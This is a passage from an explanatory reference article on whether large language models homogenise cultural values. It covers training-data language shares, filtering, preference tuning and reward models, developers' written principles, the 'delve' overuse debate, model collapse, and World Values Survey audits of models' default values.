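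Murru and Selva borrow the phrase "stereotyped variety" for this pattern. Each user gets the version of mainstream opinion that supposedly suits a person like them, so the replies look pluralist but leave out views outside the mainstream of either camp. A right-wing woman who supports surrogacy on libertarian grounds might not find her position in any of the replies. The replies also make some assumptions without acknowledging them. For example, ChatGPT explained that countries less influenced by Catholic doctrine, such as the United States and Canada, tie reproduction less to absolute moral principles. Murru and Selva point out that this presents the United States as more secular than Italy, and secularism as an advantage.

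Murru and Selva ran each prompt only once, because they wanted to interpret replies that a user could plausibly receive, not to estimate how common these were. Chatbots vary their wording, and sometimes their content, between runs, so any single contrast between a man's answer and a woman's may be due to chance. The last question also differed, with women asking for advice and men asking how an Italian man goes about surrogacy. The shared repertoire is a safer finding, since it appeared in both chatbots and across the profiles. Murru and Selva recommend observing real users to find out whether Italians who read such answers begin to think in these terms.

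### Empire and homogenised thought

Other writers have kept the language of empire. In *Rebranding empire in the age of generative AI*, a short essay in *Frontiers in Communication*, Lakshmi (2025) describes an "algorithmic empire". Critics of digital colonialism had mostly worried about Western companies' control of the channels through which culture travels. Lakshmi argues that models also make the content. Developers gather stories and symbols from the web, and the model then controls access to them and rewrites them to suit each user. Somebody can ask for a Ghanaian folktale without any contact with a Ghanaian. Disney's writers had to invent Inca-Blinca themselves, but now any user, quite possibly a Peruvian, can have a model invent a country like it.

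The essay is a polemic, and its sources don't always support its claims. Lakshmi claims that ChatGPT turns traditional Philippine stories into Disney-like plots, but the article she cites is from 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out. She acknowledges that no study directly links image generators to the commercial copying of Ghanaian kente cloth, and she calls for fieldwork on how artists and teachers use or reject these tools. Her evidence concerns how models portray cultures and doesn't establish how those portrayals affect the people in them.

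King, Abbas and Jegić (2026) use the theory more traditionally in *The political economy of AI*. Like Schiller, they connect media content to military and commercial power, in their case an alliance of Israel's armed forces, technology companies and universities. They compared ChatGPT's English and Arabic answers about Palestine and report that both left out historical and legal context, including Palestinians' right of return. They did not test how the answers affected readers.

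Psychologists and computer scientists have raised a similar concern without using any theory of empire. In the opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) begin, like Zuckerman, with training text that over-represents rich, English-speaking societies. They add that training favours frequent patterns over rare ones, and that tuning for helpfulness narrows the range further. In their account, people who use the models to write, form opinions and solve problems then absorb some of the models' habits and publish text that is used to train later models.

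Sourati and colleagues expect language, perspective and reasoning to become less varied. Their example for reasoning comes from older research on how children group animals. Menominee children in the United States often group animals that share a habitat or depend on one another, while European-American children tend to sort them by biological category. If every child learned about animals from an assistant that sorted them by biological category, grouping them by habitat or dependence might become rarer, even if no one argued against it.

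They also worry that models may "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech". This is close to Gramsci's idea of common sense, but they refer instead to the sociologist George Ritzer's theory of "McDonaldization", in which the pursuit of efficiency and predictability displaces local variety. In Grimmett's university news article *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that even people who never use a chatbot may feel pressure to write in a certain way if everyone around them does.

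Sourati and colleagues accept that diversity has drawbacks, since a shared standard makes it easier to coordinate and can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. They also acknowledge that nobody has followed users for long enough to know the lasting effects on how they reason. The narrowing of whole societies' thought is therefore a forecast based on short experiments and on studies of the models themselves.

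### Three claims that often run together

These arguments tend to conflate three claims: that models lean towards one culture, that rival models resemble each other (output similarity), and that societies are growing more alike. Evidence for either of the first two is often used to support the third, but neither implies it.

*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models on two cultural dimensions. It warned of "a form of algorithmic cultural imperialism" because of GPT-4's Western default, although it had measured no effect on any society. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is more careful, saying that if models' advice systematically favours individualist norms, they may push collectivist societies towards those norms.

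Models could all give identical answers without making societies' values more alike. Suppose every model had Swedish values by default. Values in Nigeria and India would stay as far apart as before if people there ignored the models' advice, or if both countries moved the same distance in the same direction. The models might also drop the Swedish default once they had a user's location. Every company's models would then give all Nigerians the same Nigerian answer, which would not move Nigeria's values towards any other country's.

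People can also adopt the same idioms without adopting the same values. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, a theoretical article on language change, distinguishes the spread of a linguistic form from convergence. Speakers may pick up a word that chatbots use often and keep all their other words for the same thing, in which case the word has spread but their language is as varied as before. Han adds that even if language did converge, researchers would need separate measures of judgement or reasoning to show that thought had converged too. A Nigerian and a Swede could both write "it is important to set healthy boundaries" and mean different things by it.

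### When a gap between two societies closes

Some arithmetic shows how these claims fit together. The formula and the numbers are this reference's own illustration, and they are not estimates.

Imagine a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means that family duty should always come first and 10 means that a person's own wishes should. A society *s* has an average position *v* on it, and the model's default is *m*. Adaptation, *a*, is how far the model moves from its default towards the user's society. At 0 it gives everyone the default, and at 1 it answers as the user's own society would. Uptake, *w*, is how far people move from their old position towards the model's answer, so 0.1 means a tenth of the way. Then:

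new position = (1 − *w*)*v* + *w*[*m* + *a*(*v* − *m*)]

The square brackets contain the model's answer. If two societies use the same model, with the same adaptation and uptake, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − *w*(1 − *a*). For example, if the societies start at 3 and 7, with a default of 7 and an uptake of 0.1, the second stays at 7 because it already matches the model's default.

| Adaptation (*a*) | Model's answer to the society at 3 | That society's new position | Gap, previously 4 |
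|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Broadcasting is the case where *a* is 0, because every country gets the same episode. In the bottom row, the model exaggerates the difference between societies, for example by treating Nigerians as more bound by family than they are. Users who believe it become less like the other society. Zuckerman complains that Indonesians may get an American's idea of Indonesia, which could have this effect. Outsiders would then influence Indonesian life but make it less like their own.

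The multiplier does not contain *m*, so a model's lean affects where societies end up but not how much the gap closes. If the model favoured neither society, with a default of 5, halfway between them, and no adaptation, the societies would move to 3.2 and 6.8. The gap would be 3.6, the same as with a model that shared the second society's values.

Models with different defaults can produce the same result. If people in both societies divided their questions equally between a model with a default of 2 and another with a default of 8, the average answer would be 5. Differences between models preserve differences between societies only when the societies use different models. If the society at 3 used a model with a default of 3, and the society at 7 used one with a default of 7, neither would move.

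Unequal uptake can widen the gap between two societies. They might start at 3 and 5, with a default of 7 and no adaptation. If only the second uses the model, with an uptake of 0.5, it moves to 6 while the first stays at 3, and the gap grows from 2 to 3. This could happen wherever people who already think somewhat like the model take it up first. It could also happen within a country, if office workers in Lagos use chatbots every day and farmers near Kano hardly use them.

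A model can also make people within a country more alike without changing the national average. Suppose a model adapts perfectly to Nigeria as a whole but has no other information about its users, so it gives everyone the average Nigerian answer of 3. With an uptake of 0.1, a Nigerian at 1 moves to 1.2 and another at 5 moves to 4.8. Nigeria remains as different from other countries as it was, so a comparison of national averages would miss the change. Murru and Selva fear a similar effect from stereotyped variety.

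### Repetition and retraining

A single round of influence is not very realistic. If the influence in the top row of the table were repeated ten times, the gap would fall from 4 to about 1.4. This assumes that nothing pulls people back towards their old positions, but families, schools and neighbours do.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) includes this pull in a mathematical model of writing style. Each writer has a preferred style and keeps drifting towards a blend of that style and the language model's. If every writer gives the language model half the weight, the differences between writers shrink by half and then stop shrinking, so a gap of 4 on the scale above would settle at 2.

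They then let developers retrain the language model on what the authors write, which is close to the loop that worries Zuckerman and Sourati. If all the authors give the model the same weight, retraining doesn't change how far apart any two of them end up, but it does change the style they drift towards. An average of the authors' own preferences gradually replaces the model's original style, with more influence for those who supply more of the training text. So the loop alone doesn't preserve the outlook of the web's early writers, as long as people keep some preferences of their own. The result is closer to what Zuckerman fears if a few rich societies keep supplying most of the text, because the average then stays near their preferences. When authors differed in how much weight they gave the model, Thejaswi and colleagues' simulations showed less variety with retraining than without it.

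Personal models preserve more of the gap in style. If half of the new training text for each person's model comes from that person and the rest from everybody, the gap of 4 settles at about 2.7. If all of it comes from that person, the gap returns to 4. The simulations modeled style using invented numbers, so they show only what follows from the assumptions, not what is happening to anyone's values.

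The same paper suggests how people could consent to a loss that few of them want. A writer who adopts the standard style gains clarity and perhaps a kinder review, but doesn't consider what others lose as writing becomes less varied. People who refuse to conform also lose, because everyone else's writing has moved towards the standard. This can happen without anyone imposing the style, which is a problem for theories of imperialism but much less of one for Gramsci's.

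### What would count against each theory

The older theories agree that a few companies supply most of the models. They part over what users will do with them.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural imperialism | Models' defaults match the values of the countries that build them. People elsewhere move towards those values, with little influence in return, and the source countries gain power. | Defaults match some other group's values, influence runs both ways, or heavy users abroad don't move. |
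| Hegemony | Rival models frame questions in the same few ways, even when they tailor their answers. Users come to find those frames obvious, and other options stop occurring to them. | Heavy users think of as many different options as before, or regularly notice and dispute the framing. |
| Active-audience theory | People in different societies accept, bend or reject the same advice according to the values they already hold. | People in different societies move the same way after the same advice, even when they know its source. |

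Which group a model resembles matters a lot to the imperialism thesis. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Yalda Daryani, a social psychologist who works with Sourati and Dehghani, describes the models' outlook as Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. If she is right, a conservative Texan is also subject to the influence of an outlook he doesn't share, and the pattern looks more like class hegemony than one country's imperialism. Schiller might have cared less about this than about institutions. If a ministry of education rebuilt its lessons around an American company's chatbot, that would fit his definition of cultural imperialism even if the pupils' values never changed.

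Active-audience theory needs some revision for chatbots, because Hall's viewers could only decode what producers had encoded. Guglielmo, O'Loughlin and Snowball (2026), in *What Is at Stake?*, argue that a chatbot's user also helps with the encoding, since the question shapes the reply, but that this doesn't always free the user. Someone who asks a chatbot to agree that climate protesters blocking a road are terrorists may get a milder answer that defends lawful protest, and the exchange stays within conventional opinion. A user can also push back and get a refusal or a stock answer. In the paper's account, chatbot users have more ways to resist than television viewers did, but the account is theoretical and doesn't include a count of how often users resist.

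Resistance may also depend on whether people notice a model's influence in what they read. Han predicts that people will begin to avoid some of the expressions that models use most once these sound like AI. An assumption about what an elder sister owes her brother is harder to spot than a tell-tale word, particularly when the advice is otherwise sensible, so people could avoid a chatbot's wording and still absorb some of the values in its advice.

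Hegemony theory's prediction is the hardest to test, because the options people consider could narrow while their survey answers stayed the same. Suppose Nigerians keep telling the World Values Survey that family duty matters greatly to them. Before chatbots, a woman with the school-fees problem might have thought of an uncle, a savings club, her church, a loan from her husband's family or a year's delay for the brother. After years of asking chatbots, she might think only of drawing up a budget and talking honestly with her husband. She would still value her family as much as before, and the survey would record no change, because its fixed list of answers doesn't capture which options she considered. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Sourati and colleagues describe a related danger, an "illusion of ideological pluralism", in which models appear to offer many viewpoints while the real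 range shrinks.

Researchers could test for this by giving heavy chatbot users and non-users in several countries the same family problem, asking them to list everything the person facing it could do, and counting the different kinds of suggestion. Assigning chatbot use at random would be better, since people who like conventional advice may also like chatbots. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a fall in variety would support the theory. Otherwise a critic could take changed survey answers as proof of hegemony and unchanged ones as proof that it had gone too deep to detect.

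## How values and idiom enter a model

A language model's outlook comes partly from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes, and partly from decisions by the developer's staff and contractors, which the developer can later reverse. By contrast, the Disney writers who sent Donald Duck to Unsteadystan decided what its people owned and what they would trade it for, and an editor could have changed any line before printing. This difference matters for the theories above because a company can answer for its decisions more easily than for the contents of the web.

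### Languages and countries in the training text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's freely downloadable archive of web pages. Common Crawl concedes that its data "has always been biased towards English content". English is also the most common language on the web. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put it at 49.6 per cent of websites in February 2026, with Spanish and German at 6.0 per cent each. The same series put English at 63.6 per cent in January 2022, but changes in the counting probably explain much of the movement, since the series also shows an implausible swing in German, from 6.0 per cent in 2019 to 2.0 per cent in 2022 and then back up. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB*, a critique of W3Techs' method, argues that it overcounts English, for instance by classing a broken website as English because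 its error message is in English.

Developers can train a model on a different mix of languages from the web's. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that English made up 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, though it is the first language of only about 5 per cent of people. By contrast, about 70 per cent of the data for the research model BLOOM was in languages other than English, according to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). Exact counts are rare, but *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a set of text-processing models for European languages, lists 4.1 trillion English tokens out of 6.1 trillion (67 per cent), compared with 524 billion for Spanish and 0.6 billion for Irish.

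*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports how the Chinese company Ant Group chose the mix of languages for a trillion-parameter model. About thirty languages other than English and Chinese supplied 4 per cent of the pretraining text. In the company's experiments, lower-quality text in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, considerably reduced scores on English and Chinese tests. The researchers therefore chose a mix that protected those scores while improving performance in the other languages. Although nobody was making cultural policy, English and Chinese test scores influenced how much Arabic text was used in training.

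For the most widely used models, the public knows much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently lack a required one. It gave the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 names languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton but gives no amounts for them. Alibaba has said it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, without disclosing the proportions. The usable figures therefore come mostly from older or smaller models.

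The share of American text is even harder to establish, because people in many countries write in English. Common Crawl's statistics assign many web addresses to regions, but cannot do so for those ending in .com or .net. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) instead located the servers hosting the pages in C4, the English collection that includes Zuckerman's blog. They traced 51 per cent of the pages to the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent. The method undercounts Nigeria, since a Lagos newspaper may well rent a server in Virginia, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

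### What filters remove

Raw web text contains spam, pornography and many near-copies, so developers discard most of it. They often train a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or published books, and drop pages that score low. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The filter's scores did not correlate with factual reliability or literary acclaim.

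Safety filters can have similar side effects. The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 per cent in White-aligned English. Even Apertus, a Swiss model with openly documented data, depends on such judgements. It covers more than 1,000 languages in roughly their proportions on the web, but according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its developers removed documents that a classifier marked as toxic and put most datasets through quality filters.

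These filters favour a society's prestige dialect, which fits a class explanation at least as well as a national one. Their effect on a model's values is less clear. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained models on differently filtered text and found that removing toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. This shows that filtering can change a model's behaviour, but not that it changes the values it expresses, such as those about marriage.

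### Why small languages borrow from large ones

*TokEval* (2026) describes a training mix meant to imitate the usual imbalance between languages, with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil. A model can still write passable Tamil after training on so little of it because it uses the same weights for every language. If words in two languages appear in similar contexts, training tends to give them similar internal representations, and the model can then use what it learned in one language when it works in the other. Ant Group's researchers deliberately strengthened these links with parallel texts, including translated United Nations documents.

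This helps a Tamil speaker who asks about photosynthesis. But if the model was trained on thousands of English discussions of family money and only a few in Tamil, the same links may carry over English-speaking writers' assumptions about what a sister owes her brother. Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) found signs of such links in Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. When it translated or completed words in other languages, its middle layers often favoured the English word before the last layers produced the word in the right language. The tasks involved only single words, so the results show how a model could borrow from English but not that it borrows values.

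Imperialism in the older, political sense helps explain the shortage of training text, whatever today's companies intend. Smart and colleagues note that many former colonies still run their courts, schools and ministries in English or French, while most people speak another language at home. A colonial border also divided Hausa speakers between English-speaking Nigeria and French-speaking Niger. As a result, much Hausa conversation never becomes digital text.

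### What example answers teach

Tuning usually begins with examples of good replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how such examples affect the views a model expresses. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, starting with the base (pretrained but untuned) versions and continuing throughout tuning. Each time, they asked the same 550 questions on eleven topics, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries, and used another model to classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose.

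The models' stances changed early in training, and the direction depended on the examples. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, often avoided taking sides, and the other company's model picked up this caution from the conversations. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both sets were compiled to make models follow instructions, without any particular interest in immigration.

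Developers then usually train the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting change in stance as minimal, which understates it a little. One method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points, though most shifts were smaller. They found that the two answers in a standard pair tend to take much the same position and differ in length, tone or style, so a rater's choice reveals little about values. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, training on preferences could change the model's stance a good deal, depending on the training method.

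### From ratings to a reward

Raters' choices reach the model through a score. In the standard method, the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. Training fits the scores so that the difference between them predicts the raters' choices:

probability that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and a larger β means stronger tuning.

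Suppose the woman in Lagos could get one of two replies. Reply A starts from her right to say no, and reply B sends her to an uncle. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher than B's. A model that used to give each reply half the time would then behave as follows.

| Strength of tuning (β) | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
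| 5 | 99% | 1% |

At β = 1 the replies split the same way the raters did, but stronger tuning almost eliminates an answer that three in ten of them preferred. The scores also don't record who the raters were. Even if all 30 raters who preferred B were Nigerian, the reward model would learn only that B is less popular, unless the question indicated that a Nigerian was asking.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that pooling ratings in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, under which the largest faction doesn't always win. With more than two possible answers, one that almost everybody ranks second can beat one that a bare majority ranks first. The result may then be a compromise, but it is the same for everybody.

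Comparisons of real models show some of this narrowing. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked several models questions from American opinion polls. One tuned OpenAI model assigned more than 99 per cent probability to approving of President Biden, although the public was divided. The base models' answers were closest to those of poorer and more religious Americans, while the tuned models' answers were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained on examples with the same model after further training on preferences. After the further training, the model handled unfamiliar questions better, but its answers to any one question varied much less.

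### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce examples and ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Anthropic recruited Americans for an influential set of ratings it published in 2022. Current pools are harder to describe. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users among Anthropic's data sources.

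A rater's nationality may matter less than the instructions the rater is given. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document, reportedly from the labelling company Surge AI, that told gig workers which websites to use or avoid while helping to tune Claude. A rater in Manila who follows such a list is partly applying the judgement of whoever wrote it. Zajko, in *Autocompleting inequality*, argues from developers' own documents that commercial aims shape tuning more than any other value does. A company that sells to offices around the world has a reason to prefer bland, inoffensive answers, whoever rates them.

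Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They had ten reward models, based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way.

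Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from both families on identical ratings. The gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Only training on about 100,000 comparisons or more reduced it much, and even then both families still differed from Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards relationships more strongly than Gemma did. One-word answers are a crude measure, and the experiments don't identify what in pretraining caused the difference. But Llama and Gemma both come from Californian companies, so the difference between them can't simply reflect the developer's country.

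### Written principles

Some developers write a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model grades replies against such principles, which replaces some of the human ratings. A few people can therefore affect millions of replies by changing a paragraph of the document.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution dealt with cultural difference mainly as a matter of offence. It told the model to choose the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western traditions, or from countries that are less industrialised, less rich or less capitalist. The much longer January 2026 version tells Claude to help people on their own terms, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and to act in ways that people of many traditions could accept. Where ethical traditions conflict, it gives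 special weight to the strands that stress cooperation and compromise. A critic could object that this is itself a liberal answer to disagreement, and that strict believers of almost any faith might not choose it.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on consistency. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the company asks its models to give relevant context on moral questions, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, generally without taking a side. The exception is clear violations of basic human rights, which the model should call wrong. The model may discuss local culture, but its views on sensitive topics and its willingness to discuss them should not vary by region. In the earlier formula's terms, OpenAI wants adaptation close to zero on those topics. That prevents a model from telling people in each country what their government would like them to hear, but it also means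 one company's idea of neutrality applies everywhere.

The principles a model is trained on can change its behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues gathered principles from about a thousand Americans and tuned a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one tuned on Anthropic's own constitution and performed about as well on other tests. The experiment shows that a public can help write a model's principles, but because all the contributors were American, it doesn't show what happens when the publics of different countries disagree.

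### Why models wrote "delve"

Readers soon recognised ChatGPT by its vocabulary, and "delve" became the best-known example. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the word came from raters in Africa, because it is more common in Nigerian English. If so, idiom from a poorer country entered American models and spread around the world, which is the opposite of what theories of cultural imperialism predict.

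Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused in scientific abstracts. The words were far more common in its abstracts than in Wikipedia, news text or human-written abstracts, so ChatGPT was probably not just copying its training text. They also weren't especially common in any variety of English in an international collection of texts. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because most national samples in the collection contain about a million words, and medical abstracts in 2020 used "delve" only about 0.6 times per million. At that rate, samples of this size could easily miss a threefold difference between countries.

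Language models' overuse of certain words seems to arise during tuning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to a base version of Llama and to its tuned version, and asked both to continue. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in the tuned model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Tuning uses both examples and ratings, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

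To test the ratings, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them African, from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. Participants chose between two machine-written abstracts at a time, one of which contained more of the words that the tuned model uses especially often. After the researchers dropped careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4 per cent favoured the abstract with more of these words. When that abstract contained "nuanced", however, only 46.6 per cent favoured it, perhaps because people had already begun to associate the word with AI.

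So African raters could have slightly strengthened the habit. The experiment had no comparison group of British or American raters, who might have chosen the same way, and nobody trained a model on the choices to see how much such a slight preference would grow. Juzek and Ward offer other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Hurried people anywhere may also take elaborate vocabulary as a sign of quality when they read unfamiliar science. *Time* reported in 2023 that the Kenyan workers often mentioned in discussions of this habit had labelled violent and sexual text for a safety filter, which has little bearing on prose style.

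Ratings remain a plausible source of the idiom, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the answers raters compare differ mostly in style, but no one has proven that the source is African. Even if African raters were the source, they would have gained very little of the power that theories of imperialism are about. They might influence how ChatGPT words a sentence, but they work for low pay, and the company decides whether to keep the result.

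### Training on model-written text

Model-written text reaches later models through the web, as Zuckerman and Sourati fear, but developers also use it deliberately. The Swiss National AI Institute reports using AI-generated data for its model Apertus. In both cases, rare material is most at risk.

Suppose a proverb appears in one of every thousand texts, and a new model learns only from a thousand texts produced by an old model. Even if the old model uses the proverb at the same rate, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of those texts contains it. If the proverb is missing, the new model cannot learn it, and each generation brings another chance of loss. Common sayings are very unlikely to be lost this way.

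Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, tuned a second on the first one's output, and so on for several generations. Unlikely content disappeared first, and the later models produced more and more errors. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round.

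Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual set-up is unrealistic, because people don't delete the old web whenever a new model comes out. They trained small models on children's stories and found that errors grew when each generation's text replaced the previous text, but not when it was added to everything that came before. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, accumulation keeps the error within about 1.64 times its original level, however many rounds follow.

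Both groups measured how well models predict text, and neither looked at values. Their results suggest that keeping human writing in the training data prevents the worst outcome. Large developers already hold archives from before 2022, but these don't record what people have thought since. Developers can still find plenty of new English writing that is clearly human. They had little text in Hausa or Tamil to begin with, so machine-written or machine-translated pages could soon outnumber new human ones in those languages, and a filter that handles the language badly may not be able to tell the two apart.

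## Whose values models express by default

English web pages, contractors in Manila and a few paragraphs of written principles all have some influence on a model's values, and their combined effect is hard to predict. Researchers therefore test the finished model directly, usually by asking it questions from the World Values Survey.

### Putting a survey to a model

The researcher gives the model each survey question with a list of permitted answers, without saying who is asking. How the researcher measures similarity partly determines which country is closest to the model.

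Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with the people of 66 countries on 144 questions. They had each model answer in percentages, such as 20 per cent for the first option and 30 per cent for the second, and scored the match on each question as follows:

similarity = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of answer options. *W* is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

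One of the survey's questions asks how important religion is in a person's life. With invented percentages, the comparison might look like this:

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | |
| Country A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Country B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0.97 |

In country B, 10% of people would have to move one step to match the model, so *W* is 0.1. In country A, people would have to move 1.1 steps on average, so *W* is 1.1. Each country's overall score is its mean *W* over all the questions.

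Many other audits use the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of the world's societies based on ten of the survey's indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, "post-materialism" (roughly, ranking freedom and participation above order and prices), and the independence people want in children. The indicators place each society on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and personal choice. Sweden is high on both and Jordan is low on both. Researchers can plot a model's answers on the same chart and measure the straight-line distance to each country.

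### Two early audits

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave the survey to an OpenAI model identified only as "GPT". They collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as the survey collects in a typical country, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Across 262 items, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

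They also compared how closely GPT's answers tracked those of each country's people with an existing measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 countries the correlation was −0.70, so GPT tended to resemble a society less the more that society differed from America. On some of the statistical dimensions underlying the answers, however, GPT was unlike any of the countries.

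Two further tests used no opinion questions. In the first, GPT had to pick the two most closely related items from sets of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second, GPT had to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It favoured personal traits over family ties and social roles, as WEIRD people do, although most people in the world are not WEIRD.

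*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the Inglehart–Welzel map. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, covers five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. Each model answered the map's ten questions after an instruction that began "You are an average human being". For all but the oldest model, the researchers averaged the results over ten variants of that phrase, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

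They then repeated the test with cultural prompting, in which the instruction described someone born and living in a particular country. The last two columns give the average distance between the model's answers and each country's answers.

| Model | Closest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) | Average distance, default | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 |
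| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 |

All five models fell on the self-expression side. They differed more on religion and tradition, with no steady trend across releases. GPT-3, the oldest, had an average default distance of 2.39, almost the same as that of GPT-4o, released four years later.

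Cultural prompting, which names a country in the prompt, brought GPT-4o closer to 71 per cent of the countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. Even with cultural prompting, GPT-4o's average distance from the countries was about as large as its default distance from Uruguay.

Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the models' default values came from the English wording, the training text or the values of OpenAI's staff. GPT-3.5-turbo, the first of the five models to be tuned by OpenAI on human ratings, gave markedly more secular answers than GPT-3, but they offered the tuning only as a possible explanation.

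### Whether the lean has shrunk

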